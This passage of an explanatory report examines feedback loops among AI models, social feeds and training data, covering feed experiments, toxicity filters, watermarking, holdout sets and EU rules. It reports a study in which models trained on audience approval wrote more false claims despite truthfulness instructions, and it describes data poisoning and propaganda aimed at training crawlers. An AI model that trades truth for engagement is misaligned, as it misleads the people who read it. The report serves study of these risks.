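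The posts that people liked or shared usually matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. X's algorithm gives replies a lot of weight, so the researchers suggest a loop in which arguing with a post brings more posts like it. They inferred this from the pattern of replies and did not test it by changing how often people replied.

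An audit of the same platform suggests another explanation for part of the mismatch. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the For You feed showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. The paper attributes the extra right-leaning content to a general tilt in the algorithm, since every type of user received more of it. But toxic content rose by 80% for left-leaning users and showed no clear change for right-leaning users, which a uniform tilt would not explain.

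### Whether feeds change opinions

In several experiments, researchers have changed real users' feeds and then measured the users' political attitudes. In many of these, participants rate their own party and the opposing one from 0 to 100 degrees on a "feeling thermometer". A smaller gap between the two ratings means less hostility.

| Platform | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on hostility |
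|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | Three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X | Hostile political posts moved down | Ten days | Gap fell by 2.1 degrees |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | More constructive posts or reliable news | Up to six months | Gap fell by 1.5 degrees |

Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on other political attitudes either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. The study randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 of them completed it. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations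 into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

The difference may come from the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, while those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts as before. By the end of the experiment, the first group's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of similar users who had never switched. An algorithm can therefore influence what people see after they turn it off. The Facebook and Instagram experiment might have missed this kind of effect because its participants had already been using the algorithm.

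Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from other users. The change in opinions seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. X may also have changed its algorithm since 2023.

Other researchers have tested new ways of ranking posts. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder posts in X's feed before the user saw them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to three platforms and 9,386 people. They tested five rankings, with changes such as favouring posts likely to interest both parties or adding news from reliable sources.

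Taken together, the five rankings reduced the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues say the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. But their broader measure of hostility fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. People spent slightly longer on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit.

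### What people learn to post

These experiments compared people who all drew on the same supply of posts, so they couldn't measure how a ranking changes that supply. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this change could matter even if feeds rarely change a reader's mind. When a ranking rewards some messages, people who want an audience learn to write more of them. This changes the posts available to everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

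This change in the supply of posts would be a user loop if the new posts also trained the next ranking model. It would also make experiments on individual users underestimate a feed's total effect. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would work better if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because writers would adapt. Neither paper measured this change.

The earlier steps have some experimental support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a 2025 paper, reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and led people to choose more extreme content. The experiment did not follow a working platform through retraining.

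### A filter that also grades the result

Moderation can remove speech from training data as well as from a website. Perspective API, a free tool from the Google company Jigsaw, scores short texts for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. Publishers including the *New York Times* have used it to manage comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw is closing it on 31 December 2026.

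Developers have also used Perspective to build and test language models. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Researchers used it to remove toxic text before training in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Using the same tool for both filtering and evaluation creates a problem.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 posts in a minority dialect and 1,000 in standard English, and 50 posts in each set are abusive. This invented example shows what a biased filter could do:

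| | Dialect | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts removed | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless posts removed by mistake | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Posts left for training | 770 | 941 |
| Remaining posts that the tool calls toxic | 0 | 0 |

The developer has lost 20% of the harmless dialect posts and 2% of the others. If she checks the remaining posts with the same tool, both sets look perfect, even though each still contains ten abusive posts. This check also gives her no evidence about the harmless posts she removed by mistake. A model trained on the remaining posts will have seen less of the dialect and may write it less often or less well. Scoring the model's output with the same tool won't reveal this, because the tool gives good scores to text that avoids the dialect.

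Perspective has biases of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it wrongly flagged African American English, posts by LGBTQ people and slurs that communities had reclaimed. An early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The tool also misses abuse. It scored one Hindi insult 0.10 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English.

Some researchers trained new toxicity detectors using Perspective's scores as the correct answers. They then tested the detectors against Perspective's scores too, so a detector that copied Perspective's mistakes would do better than one that corrected them.

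Jigsaw also retrained the tool, sometimes without telling users. When researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a safety test. A developer comparing an old model's score with a new one's could have mistaken a change in the tool for a difference between the models.

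The tool's definition of toxicity assumes that toxic comments make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding such posts reduced the time people spent on social media. A feed that maximises engagement could therefore promote the same posts that a training filter removes.

Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, so this part of the loop exists in practice. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the same tool for evaluation amplifies its errors. They make a good case that the errors can go unnoticed, but they did not measure how much speech any model lost or whether the loss grew from one generation to the next.

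### Training on popular posts

A platform's ranking helps decide which posts become popular, and people repeat and imitate those posts, so ranking also affects the data that developers collect from social media. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model continues its training on popular posts.

The researchers started with a million public posts from X, then called Twitter, and defined junk in two ways:

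- **By engagement:** junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **By content:** GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they had superficial topics or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait. Its labels agreed with those of human judges 76% of the time.

They trained four small models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on either junk or comparison posts, then gave every model the same short training in following instructions. The next table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after training on different shares of junk, as defined by engagement. The first test uses school science questions, and the second requires finding and using information in long texts. The last row shows how often the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better.

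| Test | Original model | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

A 20% share of junk made almost no difference, but larger shares did more damage. Even the comparison posts made the model somewhat worse, so part of the decline came from training on tweets of any kind. Junk defined by content was less harmful. After training on only this junk, the model scored 67.7 on the science test, but its score returned to about 77 when a fifth of the posts were good.

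Training on short posts could explain why a model gives short, badly reasoned answers, but the posts' popularity also had an effect. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the model trained on popular posts scored 16.6 points lower on science reasoning than the one trained on ignored posts. Selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10 points. In most wrong answers, the model stated a conclusion without working through the question.

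#### Partial recovery

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the damage with ten times as many examples of following instructions. The best repaired model was still 17.3 points below the original on science reasoning, compared with 20 points before the repair. It recovered more on long texts, where the gap shrank from about 23 points to 9. Training on ordinary web text helped less. Feedback from a stronger model reduced the skipped reasoning to nearly its original level, but having the damaged model criticize its own answers led to more mistakes.

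The experiment shows that training on posts favoured by an engagement-based feed can make a small model worse. It doesn't show that commercial models have declined in this way, because developers mix posts with large amounts of other text, and common filters remove pages made up mostly of very short lines. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, so most of them probably had human authors. The result therefore concerns how feed ranking affects training data, which could happen without any machine-written text.

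### Models trained to please an audience

A company could also use engagement data to train a model that writes posts. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of posts about news articles, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 imaginary readers, picked the post each reader preferred. The researchers then trained each model on its winning posts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

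GPT-4o checked the new posts against the original articles for false claims. A win rate of 50% would mean readers liked the trained model's posts no more than the original model's.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Posts with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
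| Llama | Winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract highlights a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but omits Llama, whose rate fell by more than a quarter. Averaged across the two models, false claims rose only from 4.7% to 5.2% with the second kind of training. Some of these claims differed only slightly from the source article. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

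Other results support the researchers' concern more consistently. Both models encouraged unsafe behaviour in their posts more often, though the rates stayed below 2%. In a separate task about election campaigns, the rate of false claims rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The social media test used one round of training and no real readers. People did judge the sales pitches from another part of the study, and preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. To demonstrate a full feedback loop, researchers would have to publish such posts, train the next model on people's reactions and check whether false claims increased again.

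### How many posts a model wrote

Short posts are hard for detectors to classify, and the large web studies described earlier mostly leave them out. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun and colleagues estimated that between January 2022 and October 2024 the machine-written share rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium and from 2% to 39% on Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. Originality.ai, which sells a detector, classified 54% of a sample of longer LinkedIn posts as probably AI-written in October 2024.

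These figures are two years old, and current shares could be quite different. They also count posts rather than views. A platform where a model wrote a third of the posts might show people very few of them if its ranking favoured the others.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that large amounts of machine-written text can do harm even if each message is acceptable. Their main example is a public consultation in which one person uses AI to submit thousands of plausible comments, so officials can't properly read everyone else's. A moderation tool that checks one post at a time would miss the same problem on social media. A ranking model could also learn from the likes and replies of automated accounts as though they came from people.

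### Publishing for chatbots

Some website networks may publish text mainly to influence chatbots. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles a year, although the sites had few human visitors. From this indirect evidence, it suggested that the articles were meant for the crawlers that collect training data, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

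Researchers disagree about how well the tactic works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *HKS Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable.

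The questions probably explain some of the difference. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts imitated a person who already believed them or wanted to spread them. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda appeared mainly when few reliable sources covered the subject. They concluded that gaps in available information explained these references better than successful manipulation did.

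Neither study shows that the articles changed a model through training, because a chatbot can find and repeat a web page as soon as it is published. Training could still be a risk. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering 0.1% of a model's pretraining data produced harmful behaviour that survived later training. To find out whether a propaganda network has had such an effect, a developer could train two models, one with the network's articles and one without, and question both with web search turned off.

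## Where the loops can be interrupted

Developers, organisations and regulators can interrupt a feedback loop at different points. A developer can mark a model's text so that it can be excluded from later models' training data. A hospital can treat some patients without a model's influence, so that its records still show what patients' risk is without it. Researchers have tested few of these measures on a complete loop in real use, and most of the measures have drawbacks.

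### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from. A program that generates a picture can add hidden information to the file, called metadata, that identifies the program. It can also sign the metadata digitally so that tampering can be detected. Google is adopting C2PA, a standard for such records, according to Massin (2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) agree to keep existing metadata where they can and to forbid users from removing it, according to the news-standards body IPTC (2026).

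Plain text can't carry metadata. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a blog post takes the words and leaves the record behind. A statistical watermark avoids this problem by putting the mark in the choice of words. One common design works like this:

1. Before the model writes each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
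2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely, and the model picks a token as usual.
3. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

Human writing should be about half green. If g of a text's T tokens are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. A text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones scores 5.7, and a human text would almost never score that high by accident.

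Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because each green list depends on the previous token, so changing one word spoils the check for that word and the next. Suppose a rewrite leaves 40% of the tokens unchanged and still preceded by the same token. Those tokens are still 70% green, but the rest fall back to 50%, so the green count drops to about 116 and the score to 2.3. More than one in 100 human texts would score that high by chance. The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts, and a 1,000-token text with the same share of green tokens would score 5.1.

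Short texts are hard to identify even if nobody rewrites them. A post of 30 tokens with 21 green ones scores only 2.2. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the EU code requires a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so many social media posts would have none. A watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation. Making the green tokens much more likely would strengthen the watermark but could make the writing worse.

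### Why a rival's text is harder to filter

A developer holds the key to its own watermark, so it can check every page it crawls and choose how strict the check is. This is why Google researchers watermarked their translations. A developer can also log what its model writes and search new data for matches. The law firm PLMJ notes that the EU code describes logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, which identifies a file by a digital summary of its content.

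The developer doesn't have its rivals' watermark keys. The rivals have good reason to keep them secret, because anyone with a key could forge the watermark or work out how to remove it. The developer would therefore have to send its pages to each rival's detector. With ten rivals and a billion pages, that means ten billion checks.

The EU code should make this easier. By 2 February 2027, companies that sign it must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a hidden signpost that shows which detector to use. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. But Freshfields lists the groups guaranteed free access without volume limits, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and rival developers are not among them.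 Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer may also be able to turn off its watermark.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, conclude that it remains difficult to detect AI text and exclude it from training data. A developer that removes only its own model's output would still train on output from other models, so its model could keep becoming more like its rivals'. A watermark can't identify a model's ideas once a person has reworded them.

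### Archives of human text

Developers can also archive text written before chatbots became common and include it in the training data, which limited the damage in most of the model-collapse experiments. Such an archive is cheap to store, but it goes out of date. A medical archive that ends in 2021 contains nothing about later drugs. It also preserves whatever biases its writers had.

The archive therefore needs new text that people have written without a model. Paying writers doesn't guarantee that they'll work without one, since some of the crowd workers described earlier seem to have used chatbots even after researchers told them not to. A developer would have to supervise the writing or verify it in some other way, which would make each new page much more expensive than a crawled one.

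### Recording whom a model affected

In a decision loop, the organisation can log each person's score, the model version that produced it, whether staff saw it and what they did next. Without this information, a later developer can't tell which outcomes the model might have changed.

A log doesn't solve the problem by itself. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn that it isn't enough to retrain only on people who received a score but no extra treatment. If doctors skip treatment for high-scoring patients who look well, for example, the untreated patients will be healthier than their scores suggest. Staff also can't always say how far a score influenced them, because a surgeon who decides to operate may have considered it along with many other facts.

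### A 5% holdout

A more reliable method is to keep a random group of people, called a holdout set, outside the model's influence and retrain the model only on their data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested this for medical risk scores. Doctors don't see scores for people in the holdout set, but can still offer them the usual treatments.

Suppose 10,000 similar patients each have a 30% risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Their doctors arrange extra care for anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, and this care lowers the risk to 18%. The health service holds out 5% of the patients.

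| Group | Patients | Emergency admissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the score | 9,500 | 1,710 | 18% |
| Holdout | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All records | 10,000 | 1,860 | 18.6% |

A model retrained on all the records would predict a risk of 18.6%, and these patients would lose their extra care. Their risk would return to 30%, leading to about 1,200 more admissions in a year than if they had all kept the care. A model retrained on the holdout would predict about 30%, and the care would continue. The holdout would lead to about 60 extra admissions among its 500 patients. Because the health service chose these patients at random, the gap between 30% and 18% also measures how much the score and the extra care help.

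Retraining until the forecasts stop changing would not be a substitute. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors match the amount of treatment to the score, the forecast could settle at 30%. The patient would then get milder treatment than she needs, and her real risk would be 30%, so the forecast would look correct.

The holdout has to be large enough to train a good model, but no larger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, their two methods gave holdout sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3%. These figures are uncertain because they had to use synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score would improve with more patients. They found it generally safer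 to hold out too many people than too few.

This method works poorly for small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 patients had a rare illness, only about ten of them would be in the holdout, too few to estimate their risk. The health service could hold out a larger share of these patients, but then they would bear more of the burden.

A holdout works when the organisation eventually learns everyone's outcome. If it learns outcomes only for the people it approves, as in lending, it has to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject instead. Exploration in hiring and the correction for police patrols address similar gaps in the data.

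### The ethics of withholding a score

One objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor should use any information that could help her patient. Researchers usually justify randomised trials by equipoise, when experts don't know which option is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that this justification no longer applies once a score has proved useful. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else.

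Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that going without a holdout is often unethical, because the harm from bad forecasts then spreads to the whole population. They prove that using a holdout eventually leads to less harm than retraining on all the records or never updating the model, if patients' underlying risks change over time and more accurate scores lead to better outcomes.

Chislett and colleagues think the acceptability of a holdout, in which a model's predictions are withheld for some patients, depends on the model. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency admissions over the next year, and family doctors consider it as one of many factors. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so a holdout could be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its forecast every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation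 of research ethics, because a missed warning could kill someone and the patients may be too ill to give meaningful consent.

This distinction is persuasive, but it rules out holdouts in the settings where a misleading retrained model would also be most dangerous. Even in the easier cases, today's holdout patients bear the risk while later patients get most of the benefit. Choosing a new random group for each update would at least spread that risk. Chislett and colleagues also warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health service.

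### Randomising whole hospitals

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals, wards or teams will use a model, then compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials because they measure whether a model helps patients, which can't be judged from its accuracy alone. Everyone in one hospital gets the same standard of care, though patients elsewhere may get a different one. Randomising by cluster also makes doctors less likely to apply what they learn from some patients' scores to patients in the comparison group.

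The main statistical drawback is that patients in one place tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient adds less information. A standard formula accounts for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures their similarity. If the 500 patients in the holdout came from five clinics with 100 patients each, and ρ were 0.02, they would provide about as much information as 168 patients chosen individually. The margin of error on the 30% estimate would grow from about 4 percentage points to about 7.

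Trials are also expensive and can take years, and the model or the patients may change in the meantime. They are better suited to deciding whether to adopt a model than to testing every update.

### Forecasting the result of each action

An ordinary risk model predicts a patient's outcome without specifying the treatment. Prediction under intervention gives a separate forecast for each possible treatment. These invented figures show how it could help with decisions about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood.

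| Patient | Survival without ECMO | Survival with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Lung failure after a stem-cell transplant | 5% | 30% |
| End-stage heart failure, no heart transplant possible | 5% | 6% |

A model that gave only one forecast might rate both patients as unlikely to survive. The two forecasts show that ECMO could help the first patient much more. Using two forecasts also reduces the feedback problem, because the developer accounts for treatment when retraining the model.

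Randomised trials provide the best data for such forecasts. Developers can also use ordinary records by weighting the patients. If one in five similar patients received ECMO, the developer could count each patient who received it five times and each patient who didn't 1.25 times, so that both groups represent all the patients. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. If doctors chose patients who looked strong and didn't write that down, ECMO would seem more effective than it is.

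The method also fails if the hospital has stopped offering ECMO to a whole group, because there are no treated patients to count. Chislett and colleagues add that no part of the UK health service yet has the detailed records the method needs. Such forecasts may still be the best option for urgent decisions where a holdout would be wrong.

### What the EU AI Act says about feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must deal with any loops that form.

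A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. This includes foreign companies that sell in the EU. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts, and AI in some medical devices. General chatbots and social media feeds are usually not classed as high-risk. The Act exempts military and national-security systems.

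Article 15(4) leaves several gaps:

- **Periodic retraining:** It clearly covers a system that updates itself during use. It is less clear about a company that retrains its model once a year and releases a new version, which is how many of the loops in earlier sections would work.
- **Other companies' models:** It concerns a system's own later inputs, so it doesn't address text that one company's chatbot writes and another company trains on.
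- **Successful warnings:** A sepsis forecast can be accurate and still make the next model underestimate risk. It is unclear whether this counts as a "biased" output.
- **Methods:** It doesn't require a holdout, a trial or any other specific remedy.

The Act also makes providers keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For a score like SPARRA, which predicts events over a year, a provider that kept only the minimum would delete some logs before the outcomes were known.

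Article 15(4) doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
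| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. If retraining doesn't count, an old hiring tool could keep learning from its own decisions without having to meet Article 15(4).

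Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators of complex systems should act early, because by the time they fully understand the harm it may be too late to prevent it. An owner who retrains a hiring tool every six months could do so twice more during the 16-month delay. But a provider would struggle to prove that it had reduced a loop "as far as possible" before anyone had agreed how to measure one.

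### Marking rules in the EU and the US

Article 50(2) of the Act covers far more systems. It requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that computers can detect. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice by the end of July 2026. Providers must mark their output whether or not they sign. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

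The duty doesn't cover tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished may therefore have no mark, although the web studies counted such pages as machine-written. The Commission says these rules are meant to prevent deception and manipulation. Article 50 doesn't require developers to use the marks to filter their training data, so any effect on the text loop would be a side benefit.

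The US has no equivalent national rule for text. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. The state's law on police reports does cover text. It requires agencies to keep first drafts, which reveal more about who wrote what than a watermark could.

US rules on medical devices deal with retraining more directly. Under a 2022 law, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a developer's planned changes to a device in advance. The EU Act similarly lets providers of systems that keep learning make changes without a new assessment if they described those changes in the first one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* called an earlier FDA proposal for flexible updates "potentially seriously flawed", because a developer could retrain on outcomes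 that its own model had changed. Before approving a plan, regulators could reduce that risk by asking where the new training data will come from.
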